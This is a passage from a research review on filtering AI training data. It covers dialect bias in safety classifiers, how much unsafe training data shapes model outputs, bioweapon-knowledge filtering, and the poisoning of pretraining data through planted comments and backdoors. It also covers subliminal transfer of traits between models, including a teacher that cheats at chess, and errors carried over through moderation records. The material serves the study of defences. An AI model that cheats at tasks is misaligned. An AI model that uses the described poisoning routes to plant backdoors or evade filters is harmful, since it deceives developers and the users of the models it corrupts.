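| Chicano | 43.8 / 23.9 | 2.8 / 54.8 | 0.2 / 71.8 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 / 25.9 | 8.6 / 58.1 | 0.3 / 71.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 / 30.6 | 1.3 / 65.4 | 0.2 / 70.2 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 / 26.8 | 6.5 / 58.3 | 0.2 / 74.6 |

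The filters erred in opposite directions. NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as the same prompts in standard English. OpenAI's service raised hardly any false alarms but missed slightly more harmful prompts in dialect, with the largest increase in Jamaican English. LatentGuard flagged more of the harmful prompts when they were in dialect. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but it is higher recall, since a filter is meant to flag harmful prompts. However, LatentGuard's false alarm rate also doubled for African American English.

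The filters might have reacted to any unfamiliar text, so Kim and colleagues also added random typing errors to the standard prompts. They added enough errors to make the misspelt prompts as different from the originals as the dialect versions were, by a standard measure of similarity. The errors changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate by less than half a percentage point, which suggests that this filter reacts to features of the dialects themselves.

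A developer who used NSFW-T to screen the captions of training images would keep 84% of the harmless captions in standard English and 56% of those in Chicano English. The ratio of these figures is 0.67, close to the 0.62 for African American English in C4.

Kim and colleagues then retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T. When they trained it only on standard English, its false alarm rate for a dialect differed from the rate for standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points. This remedy may not work as well in practice, because the retrained filter was right on almost every test prompt, which real filters never are. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the filter may have learned to tell the collections apart.

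No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts, and a language model may exaggerate a dialect's features, so prompts from real speakers might produce smaller differences. The study shows that these filters react to wording a model associates with a dialect, but not how often they block actual speakers.

### The case for removing too much

OpenAI set its DALL·E 2 filters to favour recall, accepting many false alarms, because teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget something. This argument is strongest for severe harm, such as images of child abuse.

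Wrongly removing harmless pages also matters less when a developer has more data than it needs. In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024) blocked a whole website if more than 0.5% of its pages contained a forbidden expression, so six such pages could remove a site of 1,000. They acknowledge that they blocked many harmless sites because they prioritised recall to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models. They still had 173 million pages after this step, the largest Japanese collection for training language models at the time.

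Some evidence suggests that removal achieves its purpose. The models that Ngo and colleagues trained on their filtered data wrote less toxic text, as measured by Perspective, and did only slightly worse on standard language tests. Removal can also suit some of the people who wrote the pages, because, as Lucy and colleagues point out, not everyone wants their work in a training set.

These arguments are about the collection as a whole, and they are weaker for a group with little text in it. The C4 blocklist deleted about 24 million documents in White-aligned English and left more than 350 million, while in African American English it deleted about 185,000 and left roughly 255,000. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data at all. Stranisci and colleagues more modestly propose publishing each word list with figures on how often it flags text about different groups.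 A developer could then check before training whether a list that removes 8% of a collection removes 40% of one group's writing.

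## What does a model learn from the harmful material that remains in its training data?

In the million-document case, 1,000 harmful documents remain in a training set of 971,200. To find out whether that matters, researchers have to train one model several times and change only the amount of harmful material. They can't just compare existing models, because those also differ in design and in the rest of their data. Repeated training is expensive, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones.

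### One image model at four doses

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters on about eight million captioned images, all made by earlier image generators. LlavaGuard, a guard model for images, classified 96,000 of the images (1.2%) as unsafe because they fell into one of nine categories, including nudity, violence and weapons.

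The researchers trained one model on the whole collection and another on the collection without the unsafe images. For two more, they added copies of the unsafe images until these made up 5% of one model's training data and 9.6% of the other's. Each model generated images for the same 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them intended to produce unsafe images. The table shows the percentage of outputs that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

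| Unsafe share of training images | All prompts | Safe prompts | Prompts seeking unsafe images |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 1.2% | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| 9.6% | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |

When prompted for unsafe images, models produced more of them if they had trained on a larger share of such images, although the effect levelled off. Raising the share from zero to 1.2% increased the rate of unsafe outputs by about 4 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one point. On safe prompts, about 1% of every model's outputs were unsafe, and the differences between models were a few images in a thousand, which could be due to chance.

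The model with no unsafe training images still produced 16.6% unsafe images, compared with 20.6% for the model whose training data was 1.2% unsafe, so most of the 20.6% can't come from the images that LlavaGuard flagged. The increase of about 4 points is a better measure of their effect than the 17-fold amplification that Friedrich and colleagues describe, which compares 20.6% with 1.2%. The 1.2% is a share of ordinary training images, while the 20.6% comes from a test in which nine prompts in ten sought unsafe images. If only 1% of prompts had sought them, the same model would have produced about 1.1% unsafe images (0.01 × 22.8% + 0.99 × 0.9%), slightly less than the share in its training data.

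Friedrich and colleagues used LlavaGuard both to select images for removal and to evaluate the results, which could make filtering look more effective than it was. This happened when Welbl and colleagues used Perspective for both jobs. Friedrich and colleagues therefore also evaluated the outputs with three other classifiers. The clean model's rate of unsafe outputs ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on the classifier, but with all three, the rate was 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points higher for the model whose training images were 1.2% unsafe.

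A second training run reproduced the rates for the 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% models to within 0.4 percentage points. Rates varied more in a larger check with five training runs per collection, where the clean models' rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% depending on the random numbers used in training and in generating the images. The first row and first column of that check's published table contain the same five figures, which looks like a copying error, so its averages deserve little weight.

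The effect also depends on what the unsafe images show. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection, and nudity made up 27.9%, but training on that collection instead of the clean one raised the rate of weapon and drug images by 0.8 points and the rate of nudity by 1.8. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, while hate or humiliation depends more on how the parts of a scene combine. A filter with good average recall could therefore still leave harmful training data if it often misses nudity.

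### Share or number

A collection may contain many unsafe images either because it is large or because a large share of its images are unsafe. To separate these two factors, the researchers also trained models on smaller collections.

| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
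| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training data, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the training set had eight million images and 26.2% when it had one million. Cutting the number of unsafe images to an eighth while keeping their share at 1.2% made no clear difference. The share therefore seems to matter more than the number. The training set of 100,000 images is an exception, perhaps because it has too little variety for the model to learn normally.

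Repetition is another possible explanation. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with smaller collections went through them more often, about 26 times for one million images and three times for eight million. The model with 9.6% unsafe images therefore also trained on unsafe images about eight times as often. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a model on 0.6% unsafe images for twice the usual time. Its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, while doubling the share to 1.2% at the normal length added 1.6 points. This supports the importance of the share, but the evidence comes from a single run and the differences are small.

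If the share is what counts, the formula for the residue's share of everything that passes a filter gives the relevant quantity, and a filter with a given recall should help a large collection about as much as a small one. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to their results:

**unsafe outputs (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × dⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + dⁿ)**

Here d is the unsafe share of the training images in percent, and n is 1.16. At a d of 1.2, unsafe images add half of the maximum 10.6 points. Starting from that share, a filter with 50% recall would leave 0.6% and, according to the curve, remove about 38% of the effect. A filter with 90% recall would leave 0.12% and remove about 87%. The rate measured at 0.6% is consistent with the 38% figure. Nobody trained a model at 0.12%, so the 87% figure depends on the shape of the curve.

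### Unsafe images from safe training data

The 16.6% of the clean model's outputs that were unsafe could come from unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed. To test this, the researchers ran the other three classifiers over the training images and kept only those that all four accepted. This removed another 14.7% of the collection, mostly because of one strict classifier, Llama Guard 3. When a model was trained on the remaining images, 13.6% of its outputs were still unsafe.

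Friedrich and colleagues also argue that unsafe images LlavaGuard missed can't explain this floor, because at least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the images it had passed. That is far below the rate of unsafe outputs, but the comparison has the same flaw as the 17-fold figure. In their own experiment, 1.2% unsafe images raised the rate of unsafe outputs by about 4 points, so another 1% that went undetected could easily matter. The model trained on the stricter collection is better evidence for their argument, but part of the 13.6% could still come from images that all four classifiers missed, since different classifiers often make the same mistakes.

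The researchers think the model combines things it learned from harmless images. It might learn what a knife looks like from kitchen scenes and what red liquid looks like from pictures of paint. No filter that judges images one at a time could prevent this without removing many ordinary pictures.

Replacing the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns a prompt into numbers, reduced the problem more than stricter filtering did. With SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to ignore unsafe concepts, the clean model's rate fell to 9.6%. Training on 1.5 million real web photographs, again excluding any that LlavaGuard flagged, raised the rate to 23.1%. The study does not establish why, but real photographs may make a model's images more realistic, and classifiers may flag realistic images more often.

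Much of the benefit of filtering also disappeared when the researchers trained the models further on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers had labeled safe. Developers commonly train models further before release, for example to make the images they generate more attractive.

| Unsafe share of original training images | Unsafe outputs before | Unsafe outputs after |
|---:|---:|---:|
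| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

After extra training, the clean model's advantage over the model trained on the original collection shrank from about 4 points to 1.3, probably because that training made all the models better at producing realistic images, including unsafe ones. A developer who tests a filter's effect before this stage could therefore overestimate how much safer the released model will be.

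### Dangerous knowledge in text

An image generator can combine harmless parts into an unsafe picture, but a language model probably can't work out laboratory details that it has never read. Filtering might therefore work better against dangerous knowledge than against unsafe images. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They then tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to weapons work but not itself dangerous.

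Training had a long main phase and a short final one with extra scientific text. In the main phase, the word list passed 91.58% of documents, and the researchers deleted all the rest. Their two filters differed only in the final phase:

| | Main phase, 500 billion tokens | Final phase, 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Word list alone, 8.42% of documents removed | Word list alone, 9.36% removed |
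| Weak filter | Word list alone, 8.42% removed | Word list, then classifier, 4.96% removed |

The names are relative, since even the weak filter deleted every document that the list flagged in the main phase. In the final phase, the weak filter replaced the documents it removed with others that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the training data would still include plenty of science. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than necessary so that little harmful material would get through.

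"Deep Ignorance" reports that filtering the training data left models with little of the targeted knowledge and no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted relearning that knowledge when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as much as models could withstand when developers had instead tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

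The filters achieved this even though they probably left many relevant documents in the training data. The word list had a recall of about 98%, so if 1% of the 410 million documents were relevant, which is only a guess, it would have missed about 82,000. A model could be trained on all of these and still do poorly on the test, because broad knowledge of a subject comes from many documents that repeat and explain one another. But the filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in their prompts, so removing a fact from the training data doesn't stop a chatbot from using it if the chatbot can find it with a web search.

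A similar experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a new model on the remaining text. Its accuracy on WMDP questions was 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered text. Because each question has four possible answers, guessing gives 25%. The unfiltered model was therefore 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, a reduction of a third:

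**(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%**

If a model either has learned an answer or guesses at random, these figures would mean that the unfiltered model learned about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7%. The filter did not significantly reduce the model's scores on general knowledge, science, code or prose.

The two results can't show which filter was better. The unfiltered model in O'Brien and colleagues' study answered about half of the biology questions correctly, so there was much more knowledge for filtering to prevent. The Anthropic team also chose a threshold to preserve other abilities, while O'Brien and colleagues preferred to err on the side of removing too much.

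The Anthropic team had difficulty choosing a classifier. It had no labelled documents, so it asked a Claude model to write harmful and harmless ones and tested most of its classifiers on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole collection would have cost too much, so the team used the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

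The second step made the filter worse. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote for the test. They also read samples of what the small classifier flagged and found that these matched the material they wanted to remove, which is evidence of good precision but doesn't show how much of that material the classifier missed.

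### How much a classifier's mistakes matter

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* measures the effect of using a worse classifier. The researchers again used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on text with either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens removed.

Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. Models can learn from the medical fragments that a document filter leaves behind. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, similarly picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents.

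To imitate a worse classifier, the researchers reversed some of its decisions at random. If a classifier has an error rate e and someone reverses a share s of its decisions, then

**new error rate = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)s**

The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, so reversing 5% of its decisions would raise the error rate to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, while further increases did less and less additional damage. Random reversals may not imitate real mistakes well, though, because a real classifier is more likely to miss one subject consistently. A model could then learn that subject well without learning the rest.

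A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier. Suppose a collection has 100 million medical tokens and 900 million others, and a developer can choose between two thresholds:

| Threshold | Medical tokens removed | Other tokens removed | Medical tokens left | Other tokens left | Medical share of what is left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Higher | 80% | 5% | 20 million | 855 million | 2.3% |
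| Lower | 98% | 40% | 2 million | 540 million | 0.4% |

The lower threshold makes the filter far less precise, but it leaves only a tenth as much medical text. The remaining 540 million tokens may be enough for the model to learn everything else, especially if it is large, because larger models learn more from each example. In the experiments, the strictest filters came closest to removing medical ability while keeping other abilities, provided the model was large enough. They also made every model somewhat worse at other subjects. A low threshold can also remove much of a small group's writing.

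*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) suggests that removing too much data hurts performance more as developers use more computing. The paper compares a sample of 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. The filters selected for language or quality, not safety. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters predicted ordinary text best when trained on the unfiltered sample, after enough passes through it.

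Larger models could learn even from junk. Adding web pages with the words in random order usually improved a model with 330 million parameters. However, the test measured how well models predict text, and a model that learns useful things from bad pages can presumably learn harmful things from them too. The experiments also used small collections that the models trained on repeatedly, so a developer with more text than it can use would lose less by filtering.

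In the medical experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers raise the possibility that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, but they did not test this.

Removing harmful text can also make a model worse at recognising it, which makes it harder to teach the model how to respond to it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites earlier studies that found this with toxic text. The medical models did not have this problem when the researchers removed only the medical tokens. After further training to refuse medical questions, they refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered other questions. The researchers suggest that these models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Insults often consist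 of ordinary words, so a model can't recognise them that way.

### When a few documents are enough

Planted text can influence a model even when it makes up a tiny fraction of the training data. Someone can try to change a model's behaviour by writing documents and putting them where a web crawler will find them. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to create one, regardless of the size of the model or its training set.

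This is the opposite of the result for unsafe images, where the share mattered more than the number. The results probably differ because of the rest of the training data. Millions of harmless images also influence how a generator responds to a prompt about a beach or a fight, so they dilute the effect of the unsafe ones. But if a phrase occurs only in the planted documents, no other text trains the model to respond to it differently, so adding more ordinary text makes no difference.

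In a collection of 410 million documents, 250 planted ones make up about 0.00006%, far too few to affect an average or to appear in a random sample of practical size. A filter with 90% recall would miss 500 of 5,000 planted documents, which is still twice the number that Souly and colleagues needed. Even 90% is optimistic, because planted text may contain nothing that a harm filter is designed to detect.

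In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would survive the ordinary steps of preparing web data. They simulated these steps on copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites. Text in public comment sections could survive, but text in automated advertisements could not, because crawlers usually save a version of the page that doesn't include it.

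For comments, the estimate has three parts. About 3.4% of crawled pages had a comment section. When the researchers replaced existing comments with planted ones, 71.9% of them remained after software had extracted the main text from the page. The filters of Dolma 3, an open training collection, then kept 5.5% of the pages concerned:

**0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%**

By this estimate, about one crawled page in 750 could carry planted comments into the final collection. That would be about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. Other developers use different filters, so their figures could be higher or lower.

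Dolma 3's filters check a page's language, form and quality. They kept 7.2% of pages with the original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. A bad comment below a good article passes because the filters assess the page as a whole. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text or removing them. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. In the researchers' test, this step removed planted nonsense but preserved about two thirds of planted claims.

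The researchers also trained models on planted claims that favoured one company over a competitor, then measured how often each model preferred that company in new comparisons. A model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred it 52.5% of the time with no planted text in its training data, and 63.7% of the time when planted text made up 0.001% of the data, or one token in 100,000. With the same share of planted text, the smallest model's rate rose by only 3 percentage points.

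Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, in which a model trains on examples of helpful conversations. The larger model's preference fell to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a model without planted text. An instruction-tuned chatbot may therefore show little sign of planted claims, at least at this model size. The experiment did not test whether instruction tuning would remove backdoors.

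### Training against what the filter removed

A classifier's mistakes can have further effects if developers use the removed text as well. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also studied medical knowledge. Their classifier ranked documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked ones, which contained 20% of all tokens. They then used the top 5% to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, with θ for the model's parameters, the two kinds of training step are

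**ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × gradient of the error on retained text**

**suppression step: θ ← θ + cη × gradient of the error on removed text**

The gradient is the direction in which the error increases fastest. An ordinary step moves the parameters a small distance, η, in the opposite direction. A suppression step moves them along the gradient to increase the error, and c makes the distance larger. Training included one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones.

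Suppression made medical knowledge harder to restore than filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi measured this by training each finished model on medical research papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. In models with about one billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens after document filtering alone, 0.23 million after token filtering, and 2.09 million after suppression. Restoring the knowledge after suppression therefore took about 20 times as many tokens as after document filtering, but still only 0.01% of the number used in the model's original training.

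When the same classifier filters the training data and selects the text used for suppression, a medical document it misses stays in the ordinary training data and is left out of the suppression text. The model learns from that document, and suppression can counteract this only if its effect carries over from other medical documents. Some carryover does occur, since the models became worse at medical papers and exam questions that the suppression steps had not used. But if the classifier misses a whole branch of medicine, the model could learn that branch with little interference from suppression.

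A false alarm can also do more damage with suppression than with filtering alone, because suppression can train the model to predict a harmless document badly as well as removing it from the training data. Using only the top 5% for suppression limits this, because the documents with the highest scores are more likely to be medical. This limit would not help a group whose harmless writing regularly gets very high scores. The model would lose that writing from its training data and also become worse at predicting similar text.

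Glarou and Jaggi reason that both kinds of error should have these effects, but they didn't vary the classifier's quality to measure them. Some damage spread beyond medicine. In the largest model, suppression increased the error on biology questions somewhat more than document filtering alone did, though the overlap between biology and medicine could explain this even if there were no false alarms. Some of the tests used the same classifier to label web pages as medical or general, so they could miss documents it had misclassified in the training data. The medical papers and exam questions came from other sources, so they provide a more independent check.

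## Can screened model outputs and moderation records carry the errors into the next system?

Developers often reuse filtered material. They may train a new model on another model's screened answers, or train a new filter on an old filter's decisions. The new system can then inherit faults that the screening missed.

### A preference passed on in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a language model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when that output is unrelated to the trait. They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A rule-based filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists without the owl instruction. When asked for its favourite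 animal, the student often named the owl.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model instructed to love cats. When training could change all of the student's parameters, the student named cats 3% of the time. When the researchers froze those parameters and trained only a very small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, the student named cats 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full training also passed on a strong preference. Screened data that seems safe in one training run can therefore transmit a trait in another.

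The filter in these experiments made no mistake, and a word list or a guard model would also be right to pass "654, 823, 571", because the list is harmless and doesn't mention cats. The signal is in how often and in what order the teacher produces particular numbers. Suppose the instruction makes it write 571 in 1.2% of positions instead of 1.0%. Nobody could notice that in one list of ten numbers, but in 10,000 such lists, 571 would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000. That difference is six times the typical random variation, and a student could learn it. This is a coverage gap, so lowering a classifier's threshold would only remove more harmless lists. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also warns that standard audits of training data would not catch the signal.

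A developer could instead compare number frequencies across the whole collection with those of a model without the trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much of the signal these frequencies carry. They replaced each number in an ordinary model's lists with a random draw that matched the biased teacher's frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A frequency check could therefore miss most of the signal in some models. Even if it found a difference, it wouldn't show that the difference was related to cats.

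### Whether the models must share a starting point

Cloud and colleagues found that preferences passed through numbers only when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and the student learns a similar shift because that helps it predict the teacher's numbers. Part of that direction is specific to one model, so the shift is less useful for predicting a different model's numbers.

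Later experiments found some transfer between unrelated models, but it was usually much weaker. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named them in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

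Tang and colleagues separately varied the starting parameters and the order of the original training data. They compared each student with control students trained on number lists from a model without the preference.

| Pythia teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
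| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, but having one makes a large difference. The last column overstates transfer between the unrelated pairs because it leaves out the runs that failed to beat every control. The strongest transfer between different models also tended to follow long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. Still, one student with different starting parameters and a different data order gained 61 points, so using an unrelated model reduces the risk but does not remove it.

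The condition matters less when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary prose, screened it for the teacher's preferred animal and related words, and trained the students to match the teacher's probabilities at each position. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Screening the text could not remove this signal, because the student also learned the probabilities the teacher gave to words that never appeared. In a related test with copies of one model, the researchers also removed animal names from the probabilities, and transfer fell sharply but did not disappear.

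### How robust the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is a fragile by-product of low-rank adapters. In its experiments, medium-sized adapters transmitted preferences best and full training transmitted none. Feng and colleagues reproduced the pattern for adapters and traced it to the use of one learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every adapter size. When they tuned the rate separately for each size, the smallest adapters transmitted the most. Together with the success of full training on more data, this result is good evidence against the claim in the title.

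The effect is still fragile in other ways. Nief and colleagues trained one student model with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which tells the model its name. The student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when they tested it with that instruction and in 12.9% without it. A developer could miss an acquired trait by testing a model under conditions that differ from those in which people use it.

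The highest published figures also come from favourable settings, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that produced the most transfer. When they chose the rates at which the model best predicted unseen number lists, as a developer might, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred.

A preference for an animal is harmless, but other traits can pass from teacher to student models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer ordinary instructions. They removed prompts and answers with words related to counting or spelling, which left 11,000 prompts. A student trained on the remaining answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number lists, did so for 23.5% of such prompts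 and for none with men's names. When a teacher cheated at chess, its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

In the French and chess experiments, the students also learned from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than text alone. The researchers deliberately planted all of these traits. The experiments show that screened data can transmit such behaviour, but they do not measure how often a chatbot's accidental faults pass into its successor.

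### Ordinary text and the choice of what to keep

Better filtering can help when the training data is ordinary language. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model instructed to favour something, such as Catholicism, answers everyday questions. Rules and a language model told what to look for then remove answers that hint at the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, but some hints had survived the filtering. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200.

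A different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of a sample of the answers with such words and 2% of the others. At those rates, in a collection of 100,000 answers, it would reject about 250 with a listed word and 1,990 without one. A filter using only the word list would therefore miss most of the answers Gemini rejected, although some of those may be false alarms. With the smallest adapter, student models trained on a new collection filtered by Gemini named Catholicism about half as often. This result comes from a single training run, and much of the effect remained even with the stricter filter.

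A bias can also come from the choice of existing text, without a teacher writing anything. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers start with pairs of answers in which people have preferred one to the other. They calculate how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" strengthens a model's preference for the same answer:

**score = [log P(preferred) − log P(rejected)] with the instruction − [log P(preferred) − log P(rejected)] without it**

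The researchers score text pairs using the probability that a model gives to an answer, then train a student model on the highest-scoring pairs. The student can acquire a preference for owls. A content filter also chooses which existing text to keep, but these experiments selected text specifically to transmit a bias, so they don't show that an ordinary safety filter transmits one.

### Training a new filter on an old one's decisions

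Moderation records can pass on errors in a much simpler way. Reviewers usually check only what a filter flagged, which is also what causes verification bias in audits. A company that trains a new filter on these records may treat everything the old filter passed as harmless. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which items get a reliable label.

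In the million-document case, reviewers would confirm 9,000 of the 28,800 flagged documents as harmful and clear the other 19,800. The 971,200 passed documents would enter the new training set labeled harmless, including the 1,000 harmful ones that the old filter missed. Suppose classifier A reproduces these labels perfectly, while classifier B also catches 500 of the 1,000 missed documents.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
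|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful documents caught, of 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Recall according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 90% | 95% |
| Precision according to the records | 100% | 94.7% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |

Classifier A improves on the old filter because it no longer flags the 19,800 harmless documents, but it misses the same harmful documents. Classifier B is better still because it catches 500 more harmful documents, but the records count those as false alarms. A company that relied on the records would choose A, and further training on the same labels would push B towards A.

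The loss can grow if the company repeats the process. Suppose each new filter catches 95% of the kinds of harm its predecessor caught and none of the kinds its predecessor missed. Recall would fall from 90% to 85.5% after one replacement and to 81.2% after two.

Real classifiers don't reproduce their training labels perfectly, so the new classifier may flag the missed documents if they resemble the 9,000 confirmed ones, even though they were labeled harmless. This is less likely if the old filter missed a whole category, such as abuse in one language, because nearly every example of that category would be labeled harmless.

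The company can expose the problem by reviewing a random sample of the passed documents. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten harmful documents, and classifier A would pass all of them despite its perfect recall in the records. Ten examples are too few to train a classifier well, but they show which kinds of material to search for. The company can also leave unreviewed documents out of the training data, or mark them as unlabelled, instead of labelling them harmless.

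### HaloGuard and one-sided examples

A filter can also learn the wrong rule when one kind of text appears almost only among the harmful examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports this problem in the development of a guard model for user prompts. The developers at first translated only harmful prompts into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

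As a remedy, the developers paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and translated both. For example, they might pair a prompt about arson with one about investigating fires. Neither the language nor the alarming vocabulary could then indicate the right label.

The developers say the remedy only partly worked. The smaller model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. These figures probably cover only Hindi and Thai, because the published averages are consistent with a test that included no other Indic or Southeast Asian languages.

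The text compares the two figures with an English false alarm rate of 4.3%, which comes from other benchmarks. The table with those figures gives 22.1% for English, which is probably the fairer comparison. By that measure, the model did about as well in Chinese, Japanese and Korean (22.5%) and in languages written in Arabic script (22.9%) as in English. So non-Latin script in general doesn't seem to raise the false alarm rate, but something about the Hindi and Thai prompts does.

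The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. This can't be the whole explanation, because they made up only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data.

Other automatic steps could also have made the data one-sided. The models that translated the prompts typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful ones in each language, leaving fewer harmful examples. One refusal in Swahili was labelled harmless because the refusal detector looked for English phrases. Another model, which checked whether translations of harmful prompts had kept their meaning, rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations into Amharic. The check did not apply to harmless prompts, so leaving it on would have removed nearly all the harmful Amharic examples, the reverse of the original mistake. The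 developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

Selective review also affects *HaloGuard 1.0*'s test results. The developers examined 1,420 cases in which the guard disagreed with English benchmark labels and judged 51.5% of those labels wrong. Correcting them lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. But the developers reviewed only disagreements, so a harmful prompt that both the benchmark and the guard had classified as harmless still counted as correct. They also judged the cases by their own policy, which may differ from the benchmarks' policies.

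Some training data for filters comes from real chats. *HaloGuard 1.0* used 5,603 examples from WildChat and 5,082 from ToxicChat, two collections of conversations with chatbots, as some of its examples of realistic wording. It doesn't explain how those conversations had been moderated beforehand, so we can't tell whether they include material that an earlier filter missed. Companies do not appear to have published how many of their own moderated chats they use to train new filters, or how many of the chats that passed moderation a person has reviewed.
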